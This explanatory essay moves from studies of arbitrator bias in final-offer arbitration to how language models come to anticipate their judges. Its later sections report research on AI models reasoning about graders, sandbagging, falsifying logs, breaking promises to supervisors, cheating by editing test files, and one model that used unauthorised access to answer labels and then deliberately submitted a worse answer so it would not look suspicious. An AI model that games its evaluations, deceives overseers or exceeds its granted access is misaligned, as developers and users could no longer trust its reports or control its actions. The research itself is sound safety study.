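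The test for bias lets the two offers affect the outcome separately and estimates α, the weight on the distance to the employer's offer. An α above 1 indicates bias towards the union, and one below 1 indicates bias towards the employer. The estimate was 0.75 for 1979 (standard error 0.19) and 1.48 for 1980 (standard error 0.36). Neither differs significantly from 1, and they fall on opposite sides of it.

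Failing to reject α = 1 doesn't prove that α is 1. The 95% confidence interval for 1980 runs from about 0.8 to 2.2, so the arbitrators could have counted the employer's distance at double its true size without the test detecting it. But even a weight of 2.2 would only lower the predicted share of employer wins from 30% to about 22%. Most of the gap between an even split and the observed 26.6% would still be due to where the offers lay.

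The test also detects only one kind of unfairness. An arbitrator who believes that police officers deserve large raises will award them under both procedures and pass the test. In the terms used for judges generally, the comparison can detect source bias but not a misplaced standard. Ashenfelter and Bloom conclude that anyone who thinks the awards are too generous needs an argument other than the win-loss record.

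### The year that failed the test

The 1978 estimate of α was −3.90, which makes no sense as a weight on distance. It arose because employers won more often when they offered more, as expected, but *less* often when the union asked for more. No arbitrator who follows the nearest-candidate rule would behave like this, biased or not.

Ashenfelter and Bloom blame confusion in the statute's first year. A state law limited the growth of municipal spending, and employers argued that the limit applied to police pay and bound the arbitrators. Courts later rejected that argument.

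This is a weak explanation. Confusion about the law might have lowered the arbitrators' standard or made their choices more erratic, but it's hard to see why it would have helped unions that asked for more. Ashenfelter and Bloom leave that question to further research. They also proposed the explanation after seeing the anomaly. They cite the unremarkable results for 1980 as support, but those results suggest that 1978 was unusual without showing why.

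Alternatively, unions may have asked for more in towns where the facts justified more. The arbitrators knew those facts but the statistical model left them out, so high demands could appear to cause wins. The same problem could affect any year, since the probit assumes the offers are unrelated to unrecorded features of the case.

### Whether free awards reveal the standard

The comparison depends on free awards showing what arbitrators think is right. However, Bloom found in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration* that arbitrators who could set any award tended to split the difference between the two sides' offers, with almost no sign that they consulted the facts. If so, the average free award mostly reflects the offers in those cases, which may be exaggerated because the arbitrator doesn't have to accept either one in full. Ashenfelter and Bloom acknowledge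 that, in an unlikely case, the offers' influence on awards could make their test pass when it shouldn't.

*The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (Farber and Bazerman, 1984) tested the assumption more directly. Farber and Bazerman sent 25 invented wage disputes to practising arbitrators and asked them what raise they would set freely in each case and which final offer they would choose. Because the facts and the offers varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each affected the decisions. This is rarely possible with real cases, since the two sides base their offers on the facts.

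In their free awards, the 64 arbitrators who replied gave the most weight to the facts, but the offers also mattered, especially when they were close together. About a quarter of the free awards exactly equaled one side's offer. An analyst therefore has to remove the influence of the offers before using free awards to measure an arbitrator's standard.

After that adjustment, the standards under the two procedures were nearly the same. Inflation, comparable settlements and the firm's finances had similar effects in both, and the two estimates differed significantly in only 4 of the 25 disputes. The part of the standard that the facts didn't explain correlated at 0.82 across the two procedures. Farber and Bazerman could reject the hypothesis that the standards were identical, but judged the difference unimportant. They also tested whether arbitrators weighted the two final offers unequally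 and found no evidence of it.

The study probably overstates the agreement. Each arbitrator made both decisions about a dispute together and may have wanted them to match. Farber and Bazerman also dropped eight pairs of contradictory answers, assuming these were slips. Only 64 of the 584 people they contacted sent usable replies. But the study does show that experienced arbitrators can apply one standard under two procedures, as the New Jersey comparison requires.

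### Why the unions were cautious

Ashenfelter and Bloom showed that the union offers were closer to the arbitrators' standard, but could not show why. They suggest that unions may have underestimated how generous arbitrators would be, or may have been more afraid of losing than employers were.

To separate arbitrator bias from cautious offers, Kong, Silveira and Tang analyze 586 New Jersey final-offer cases from 1978 to 1995 in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*. Unions won 63% of these cases. The model assumes that each side chooses its offer with the arbitrator and the other side in mind. Every case has an ideal raise, which nobody knows exactly. The union and the employer share one noisy estimate of it. The arbitrator has a different noisy estimate and also learns about the ideal raise from the offers.

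A number ρ measures how much the union dislikes risk, with 0 meaning that it cares only about the average award. The employer is neutral toward risk. If $d$ is the gap between the offers, the best choices for both sides imply

$$P(\text{employer wins}) = \frac{\rho d}{e^{\rho d} - 1 + \rho d}.$$

As ρ approaches 0, the formula's value approaches one half, which is Farber's and Gibbons's result for parties with equal attitudes to risk. Kong and colleagues estimate ρ at 0.60. With the average gap of 1.7 points, the formula then gives employers about 37% of the wins, as in the data. They chose ρ to reproduce the total number of employer wins, so this match isn't independent evidence for the model.

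The model makes it possible to ask what would have happened with a different union. Kong and colleagues simulated the same cases with three attitudes to risk:

| | Neutral (ρ = 0) | As estimated (ρ = 0.60) | More averse (ρ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average union offer | 8.73 | 8.05 | 7.70 |
| Average employer offer | 6.00 | 6.36 | 6.41 |
| Union win rate | 50% | 63% | 72% |
| Average award | 7.36 | 7.57 | 7.46 |
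| Guaranteed raise the union would accept instead | 7.36 | 6.56 | 5.58 |

As Farber predicted, the risk-averse union asks for less and wins more often. Its average award is also slightly higher, because the employer responds by offering more, so the union gets more when it loses. Yet it values arbitration less, because it dislikes the gamble. It would accept a guaranteed raise of 6.56% instead, while a risk-neutral union would require 7.36%. This weakens the risk-averse union in any negotiation that will go to arbitration if it fails. Its win rate doesn't measure the size of its awards or its dislike of risk.

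Earlier work that took the offers as given could not have produced this table because it did not model how either side would change its offer. Treating offers as strategic also lets Kong and colleagues estimate how well informed the two sides were. Wide gaps between the two sides' offers indicate uncertain cases, and variation in offers among cases with the same gap indicates how much the ideal raise differs from town to town.

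A limitation of Kong and colleagues' model is that it assumes the arbitrator is impartial, which Ashenfelter and Bloom tested. The model's arbitrator always picks the offer nearer to the standard, so any win rate other than 50% has to come from the union's attitude to risk. Kong and colleagues justify this assumption partly by citing the earlier evidence of impartiality. The two studies therefore support each other, but the later one isn't a second test for bias.

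Fear of risk is also the model's only explanation for cautious offers, although some caution may have been misjudgment. Ashenfelter and Dahl (2003), in *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, report that hiring an expert, often a lawyer, became nearly universal over the life of the New Jersey system, and that the two sides constructed their offers less successfully without experts. When Kong and colleagues used only cases with experts on both sides, their estimate of ρ fell from 0.60 to 0.32. Perhaps some of what looked like fear of risk was inexperience at anticipating arbitrators, though unions that hired experts may also have differed in other ways.

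### Bias that the parties expect

Strategic offers can even reverse the usual link between bias and winning. Suppose both sides are neutral toward risk and know that the arbitrator weights the distance to the employer's offer by α. If we put this weight into Gibbons's conditions for the best offers, with signed distances and $c$ as the arbitrator's cut-off, they become

$$F(c) = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}(U-L)\,f(c), \qquad 1 - F(c) = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}(U-L)\,f(c).$$

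Dividing one by the other gives $F(c)/(1-F(c)) = \alpha$, so the employer's odds of winning equal α. An arbitrator who favours the union with α = 1.5 would choose the *employer's* offer 60% of the time, because the union asks for more to take advantage of the bias and the employer offers more to protect itself. With a normally distributed standard, the average award rises by about a quarter of a standard deviation while the union's win rate falls to 40%.

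So if both sides anticipate a bias, it may affect the size of the awards rather than how often each side wins. On this model, the New Jersey unions' high win rate would indicate favouritism only if the two sides had not adjusted their offers to the bias.

In 1996 New Jersey began letting arbitrators set their own awards by default instead of choosing one side's final offer, after a perception had spread that final-offer arbitration led to wages more favourable to unions. Kong and colleagues simulated the outcomes of 119 of the later cases under the old rule. The average raise would have been 3.75%, compared with the 3.70% that arbitrators actually awarded. The two sides' offers changed far more. They were on average 2.48 percentage points apart under the new rule, compared with a simulated 0.92 under the old one.

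### Baseball salaries

Major League Baseball also settles salary disputes by final-offer arbitration. In the National Hockey League, SABR's *File and Trial* explains, arbitrators may set a salary between the two sides' offers. Baseball arbitrators can't set a salary themselves, so there are no such awards to show what standard they apply, and researchers have to estimate what an unbiased arbitrator would have done.

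Two studies reached opposite conclusions about arbitrator bias because they used different benchmarks. Burger and Walters (2005), in *Arbitrator Bias and Self-Interest*, analysed 391 cases and concluded that arbitrators are biased against players, because they favoured teams 61% of the time under conditions that should give an even split. Fink (2023), in an undergraduate thesis, starts from a similar record, with teams winning roughly 60% of hearings, but calculates that teams should have won about 70%, which would mean that arbitrators lean toward players.

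*Can prior offers and arbitration outcomes be used to predict the winners* comes closer to a direct test. It found that arbitrators tend to reject an offer that is extreme compared with its rival, and that outcomes look random when the two offers are about equally reasonable. We would expect this pattern if positioning explains most results and arbitrators have no general bias toward teams or players.

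Arbitrators could still be biased against particular players. Fizel (1996), in *Bias in salary arbitration*, studied cases from 1985 to 1990 and found that Latin American players had a 33% lower chance of winning than white players with the same performance, and Black players a 19% lower chance. Minority players hadn't made riskier demands, so cautious or aggressive offers don't explain the difference, which Fizel attributes to the arbitrators. His conclusion depends on how well he controlled for performance, but he compared the players' offers before inferring bias instead of relying only on wins and losses.

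Faurot and McAllister (1992), in *Salary Arbitration and Pre-Arbitration Negotiation in Major League Baseball*, instead assume that predictably biased arbitrators get no work because one side vetoes them. That is plausible if both sides can recognise bias, but if they judge it by how often each side wins, they may veto the wrong arbitrators.

### When arbitrators know that someone is counting

Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, show in a theoretical model that publishing arbitrators' win-loss records can also change their decisions. In the model, some arbitrators always favour one side. The rest want to decide correctly but also want to be chosen for another case. For each dispute, the two sides see three candidates for arbitrator, and each side can veto one.

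Suppose people suspect an honest arbitrator of favouring employers, and in her first case the employer is right. If she rules for the employer, she looks more biased and the next union may veto her. If she wrongly rules for the union, she proves that she doesn't favour employers. When the fee for a second case is large enough, she prefers the wrong decision.

If the sides can't see past decisions, she has no reason to do this. Publishing the record helps when fees are small, because the sides can screen out biased arbitrators and honest ones keep deciding correctly. When fees are large, it can make decisions less accurate overall. Klement and Neeman offer no data on how often this happens, but their model implies that a balanced record is poor evidence of impartiality, because an arbitrator may have balanced it by deciding some cases wrongly.

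### From pay offers to model outputs

The New Jersey method can be applied to other judges if a second procedure reveals their standard independently of the candidates they choose between. For text, this might mean asking judges for their ideal answer. The method requires the same judges and similar cases in both procedures, and the candidates should have little influence on the second. Arbitrators who split the difference were a problem because the offers influenced their decisions.

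Distance is much harder to measure for text than for pay. One answer to a medical question may be closer to the judge's standard than another in accuracy but further from it in tone, so which answer is closer overall depends on how the judge weighs accuracy and tone. Even for arbitration, Kong and colleagues leave disputes with several dimensions to future work.

The New Jersey researchers could also read each side's position from a report. With text, we have to estimate an answer's position, and a poor estimate can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose a researcher compares answers of equal length, and model A wins 70% of the time because its answers are more accurate. If the researcher hasn't measured accuracy, the judge will seem biased towards A.

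New Jersey's unions and employers helped choose their arbitrators. Each side could strike three names from a list of seven and rank the other four, and the state appointed the person with the best combined ranking. This probably kept strongly biased arbitrators out of the data. Language-model judges usually face no such veto, and the company that built the judge may also have built one of the competing models. The New Jersey arbitrators' apparent impartiality is therefore little reason to expect language-model judges to be impartial.

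## How language models come to anticipate their judges

Unions and employers in New Jersey hired experts to help prepare their final offers, but a language model's answers can come close to its judge's standard without any such effort. Training, selection or borrowed data can produce this result even if nothing inside the model represents a judge. Some models also reason about who will grade them, and researchers have begun to measure how much a model's beliefs about its grader change its behavior.

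### Training against a reward model

Training a generator against a reward model makes high-scoring answers more likely, even if the generator has no information about the judge. Suppose one answer in ten opens with a summary before training, and the reward model scores those answers one point higher than otherwise identical ones. Under the training objective described earlier, with $\beta = 3$, the odds of opening with a summary rise by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$, from 1:9 to about 2.2:1, so about 69% of answers now open that way. This counts as anticipation because the developer chose the reward model to stand in for a judge.

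The generator may learn only a habit this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent trained on points learned to circle and crash into targets forever instead of finishing the race. A coding model might similarly learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without considering how anyone scores its work. The stock phrases of chat models could also be habits, since they often persist after a user asks the model to drop them.

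A model that anticipates its judge out of habit may write much the same answer even if we tell it that a different judge will read the answer. An experiment that only adds or removes information about the judge in the prompt would therefore miss most of this kind of anticipation.

Teaching a model not to game its evaluations doesn't reliably prevent it from learning to game them later. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution that included the rule "never game an evaluation". They then trained it further on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. For comparison, they gave the original model the same further training, and its rate of cheating on one benchmark of impossible programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, even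 when part of the further training still rewarded them for following the constitution. They still cheated less than the original model on short text tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks.

### Picking the variant that scores best

A developer can also train several variants of a model, test them all under one judge and release the winner. This selects for the judge's preferences even if the variants have no information about the judge and the judge's choices don't change any model's weights.

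Picking one of 16 variants conveys at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of information about the judge, whereas a dataset of 100,000 two-way comparisons can convey up to 100,000 bits. Selection is also limited to differences that already exist among the variants. If all 16 write long answers, none will be well positioned for a judge who likes short ones. But a developer who trains new variants from each winner and selects again can gradually move the model much closer to the judge's preferences.

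Part of the winning variant's score may also be due to luck. The gain from good positioning remains when the same judge makes a fresh set of comparisons, but the gain from luck disappears. How much selection raises scores on public leaderboards depends partly on how many variants a developer can test.

Selection can favour models that anticipate their judges even when developers are trying to remove bad behaviour. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out that developers turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into new tests, then improve their models on those tests. A model that misbehaves only when nobody is monitoring it would pass, so this process may keep selecting for models that correctly guess when someone is watching.

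### Shared training data and ancestry

*Preference leakage* occurs when a judge favours a generator because the two are related. The judge may have written the generator's training data, one may have been trained from the other, or both may belong to the same family of models. Again, the generator needs no information about the judge itself, because it learns the judge's preferences from the data. If a judge prefers explanations that begin with a short example and also writes that way, a model trained on its text will tend to write that way too.

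A judge can easily be related to the model that wrote the training data, because a developer who wants the strongest available model to write data will often want a similar one to judge. Khursheed and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents for training gpt-oss-20b, Claude Opus 4.8 to write questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the answers, so one family of models supplied both training text and the judge. Nothing in the results indicates that this affected the scores, and any effect may have been small because gpt-oss-20b itself wrote the example answers for fine-tuning.

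Leakage isn't anticipation if the developer would have used the same training text under any judge, although the resulting positioning raises the win rate just as much. Even then, the generator isn't a blind candidate, because text written by the judge or related models contains information about the judge. A researcher who keeps all mention of the judge out of the prompt could easily overlook this.

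Leakage also makes bias and positioning unusually hard to separate. A judge that often picks a related model's answers may prefer a certain style regardless of source, or it may favour text from its own family. When only related models write in that style, the two explanations predict almost the same choices. Testing the judge on answers from an unrelated generator with the same style would help to tell them apart.

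### Reasoning about the grader

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and some use it to reason about who will grade the answer. This route requires more of the generator than the others, because the generator needs some concept of a grader and a prediction of what the grader rewards. Positioning then depends on that prediction, which can be wrong about the judge that actually chooses.

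A simple example appears in a short companion article to the July 2026 experiment, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). A user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model, a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

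Schoen and Nitishinskaya call such reasoning *metagaming*, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside the scenario's narrative, whether the model is in training, in a test or in use. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. In one of their examples, the model was given an impossible programming task and reasoned about whether hidden tests would detect its workaround. In another, it reasoned about whether a language model would score its answer for believability or the grader would look for certain keywords.

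Researchers studied o3 during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. Metagaming increased over this period in tests of both capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). In the alignment tests, the model remarked that its alignment was being tested in 2% of cases at first and 20.6% by the end, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the increase. In a test called Log Falsification, where a model can falsify records to avoid penalties, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

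Simple keyword searches would undercount this reasoning. During training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be monitoring or scoring it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only after extensive manual review.

Incentives also affected how often the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one version of a test called Sandbagging QA, the model was told that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly during training in this version, but not in a second version where a score *below* the threshold would block deployment. Both prompts mentioned the evaluation, so recognising it can't explain the difference.

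Later training, including alignment training, changed metagaming in different directions. The rates below compare the late checkpoint with the released o3:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
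| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the fall in Log Falsification, which looks like a success, means the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

Visible metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. Explicit reasoning about a grader may therefore have little effect on comparisons based on everyday chat prompts, and more on benchmarks whose prompts look like tests. Habits learned from a reward model, however, can affect both.

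### Grader awareness in system cards

Højmark and colleagues summarise descriptions of grader awareness in several 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's tests and risks. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, early training snapshots speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. Monitoring of the model's internal activations also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

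Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easily they can be exploited for reward, and that this distinction grew over training. Anthropic also *steered* the model, which means altering its internal activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Steering against the representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The changes were mostly in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misbehaviour. These results are little evidence of a harmful motive, but they are better evidence that grader awareness affects positioning, because judges often respond to style and presentation.

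Anticipating a judge can even lead a model to give a worse answer. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how often it anticipates its judge. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without written reasoning about a grader.

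### Measuring reward-seeking by changing beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a measurement of *reward-seeking* that doesn't rely on what a model writes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer. As with the win rate, more observations of the same kind can't distinguish them, so the researchers made the model believe that the grader and the developer wanted different things.

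Højmark and colleagues give two reasons not to simply state the grader's preference in the prompt. First, the preferences they needed were false and often absurd, for example that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain kind of quotation mark, and a model would probably not believe them. Second, a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. When they tried it, one model appeared to ignore the grader, but it had reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

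They therefore trained the beliefs into the model with *synthetic document fine-tuning*. A language model wrote thousands of invented memos, news articles, papers and style guides set in a world where the belief is true. In one such world, OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents from this world and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what users prefer. They never showed an AI system acting on this information, because the model might then have simply imitated that behaviour.

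Each set of documents had to include two parties with opposite preferences. In early experiments, the documents gave only one party's preference, and models inferred that other parties shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model might follow a grader's preference only because it infers that users share it.

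Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be the rate at which a model's code shows feature $f$ when the documents imply that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second copy 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user rather than the grader would have a negative gap. Højmark and colleagues use differences in log-odds when averaging over different features, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

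### What the o3 checkpoints did

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. None had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tests covered three matters of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Testing each style matter with six pairs of parties and two directions of preference took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

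Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in short programming tasks and in a test about keeping a promise, but weaker and sometimes uncertain in two others.

To see whether the same happens when more than style is at stake, Højmark and colleagues set honesty against completing a task. In their Broken Promises test, a model needs a certain editing tool to finish its work. To get the access rights, it must first promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it:

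| Belief implied by the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in the grader's favour | 16 points | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. If the late checkpoint had followed OpenAI's leadership, its two rates would have been in the opposite order.

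The late checkpoint already broke promises close to 87% of the time before the researchers fine-tuned it, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Documents in which the grader rewarded completion left that rate almost unchanged, while those in which the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty and promises made the copies more honest, whichever set they were trained on. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

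The pattern recurred in Log Falsification, where the gap between the two beliefs was small for the early checkpoint and much larger for the late one.

### Checks on the method

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and training had still moved it toward users. Their explanation is plausible, but the result suggests relying more on changes in the gap than on its absolute size.

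A second check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops on short programming tasks, the mean gap in favour of the grader rose after this training from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This difference fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

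The documents in this check never mentioned the tricks that the models had learned, so the models' greater sensitivity to the grader's preferences suggests that training had taught them something broader than how to edit test files. If so, training against a grader can make a generator adjust to whatever it predicts its judge will prefer, including preferences it was never trained on.

### Does reasoning about a grader show a motive?

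Critics of the metagaming research object that its definition depends on where the scenario's narrative ends, while a language model receives only text, and nothing in the text marks that point. When a user asks for a good set of tests for a program, part of the task is working out what counts as good, which may well depend on who will assess the tests and how. On this view, much of what looks like metagaming is ordinary inference about what the person who wrote the prompt wants.

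One of the published examples supports the objection. The model had to determine whether a benchmark question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". It could hardly answer without reasoning about who had written the question and why.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya claim less than this criticism implies. They describe metagaming as a kind of reasoning that is useful for many purposes and doesn't in itself cause harm. They also say that the reasons for the model's misaligned actions can't be read directly from its chain of thought, and they give the benchmark question as an example. They found no sign that the model had adopted a malicious persona. Their definition excludes cases where the scenario itself provides all the available information about feedback and oversight.

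In several of their other examples, though, the task didn't mention hidden tests or automatic scoring, and the model brought them up itself. It's hard to describe a discussion of whether a hidden test will catch a forbidden workaround as an attempt to understand the user's request. Still, the rate of metagaming shows only that a model considers its judge, not whether it then moves its answer toward what the judge wants. The experiment with opposite beliefs tests this more directly.

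A model's goal may not matter much for explaining its win rate, because a model that optimizes for usefulness to the reader and one that optimizes for a high score can produce the same answer. The goal matters when the judge's standard is misplaced, because the first model might then produce an answer that helps the reader but scores lower.

### Do the instilled beliefs measure reward-seeking?

The belief experiment has weaknesses too. Fine-tuning creates a new model, but the researchers want to draw conclusions about the original. They point out that the documents contain no examples of behaviour and that the checks on models with known loyalties mostly succeeded. But they didn't compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad set of unrelated prompts, so they can't rule out side effects from the fine-tuning.

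The documents about one party may also be more believable than those about another. For example, a grader that rewards tidy code is more plausible than a chief executive who insists on double quotes. Højmark and colleagues accept that this could distort the size of a gap, but argue that it can't explain the gap's growth between checkpoints, since every checkpoint received the same documents. But a checkpoint that has spent longer on graded coding tasks may treat claims about a code grader as more credible than an earlier checkpoint did.

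Later checkpoints might also be better at absorbing documents or remembering them while reasoning. The flat gaps between the other parties seem to count against this but don't rule it out, because better absorption would enlarge an existing lean toward the grader and leave a near-zero gap unchanged. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

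The evidence for an increase during training comes from one training run of one model family, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. Each reported rate comes from one fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, the final rates stayed within four points of each other. But any two of those copies shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

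A small gap would be hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method extensively before they got reliable results, and in some tests the models seldom recalled what they had learned. A model with no measurable gap might therefore be indifferent to its grader, or it might not have recalled the documents when they were relevant. Its training could also have produced strong habits that favour a particular judge and wouldn't change with its beliefs.

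A different objection is that many people find the models that cheat in tests do ordinary programming and design work without looking for a grader to please, though others report frequent cheating in long, unsupervised coding sessions. Højmark and colleagues can account for both experiences because they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model might rely on general habits of pleasing users in a chat but reason about graders when a task resembles its training. We therefore can't infer from the gap measured on coding tasks how much the same model anticipates its judge when it writes an essay or answers a medical question.

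## How much anticipation raises win rates

The cleanest way to measure how much a model gains from anticipating its judge is to compare blind and informed candidates under that judge. Few published studies do this. Most compare a model's score under the judge it was shaped for with a score that judge didn't influence, such as a check against known answers, a second judge's verdict or a stricter grading of the same text.

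A gap between two such scores can have several causes. If the high score falls on new prompts or in fresh votes from the same judge, it came from luck or from overfitting to the particular test cases. If it holds up in fresh comparisons, the answers are closer to what the judge prefers, and this is anticipation if someone trained or selected the model for that judge. An independent measure of quality can then show whether the judge's standard is misplaced. Anticipation and a misplaced standard often occur together, and neither requires the model to have the beliefs about a grader that the reward-seeking experiments measured.

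### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

When Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, a public voting site then called Chatbot Arena. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model developers could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second. LMArena, which operates the site, then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

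LMArena also published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, whose answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model correctly.

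The judges were Arena's voters in both cases, so this is close to comparing an informed candidate with a less informed one. LMArena's description of the model makes anticipation the obvious explanation for much of the gap. But thirty places is a poor measure of the gap's size, because The Decoder warns that score differences between models are often marginal, and that even older systems such as Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released version probably also had some information about voters' preferences, because developers usually train chat models on human preferences before release.

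It's less clear whether the voters were applying the wrong standard. The experimental version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, and Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that it also dropped in rank when the adjustment included emotional tone and emoji. Some of its advantage therefore came from presentation, though a reader may reasonably prefer a well-presented answer. In independent testing, the released version scored 49 on an index of seven standardized tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek V3. Settling the question would require running both versions on the same tests of reasoning, coding and factual accuracy. If they scored equally, the voters were rewarding something other than those abilities.

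### Picking the best of several variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million Arena comparisons and found that a few companies could test several unreleased models and publish only their best score. It counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

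This practice raises the expected score even if all the variants are the same model. Each variant receives a limited number of votes, so its measured score is its true score plus a random error. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ identical variants has an expected score of

$$\text{true score} + e_N\,\sigma,$$

where $e_N$ is the expected largest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and about 2.00 for 27.

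Singh and colleagues ran the smallest version of this experiment. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, $\sigma$ is about 11 points.

Real variants differ, so suppose their true scores under Arena's voters have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure chosen only for illustration. The winner's expected lead over the average variant is then $e_N\sqrt{20^2 + 11^2}$. About 77% of that lead, or $20^2/(20^2+11^2)$, comes from real differences between variants, and the rest comes from luck.

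| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain from luck | Differing variants: lasting gain | Differing variants: gain from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 27 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 35 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 39 points | 12 points |

On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. A 22-point gain from luck therefore raises the predicted win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to about 53%, and a lasting 35-point gain raises it to 55%. These effects are small in a single comparison but can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard.

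We attribute the lasting gain to anticipation, but it could also reflect better answers. To find out, we would compare the winning variant with the average one on a measure not used to select the winner.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

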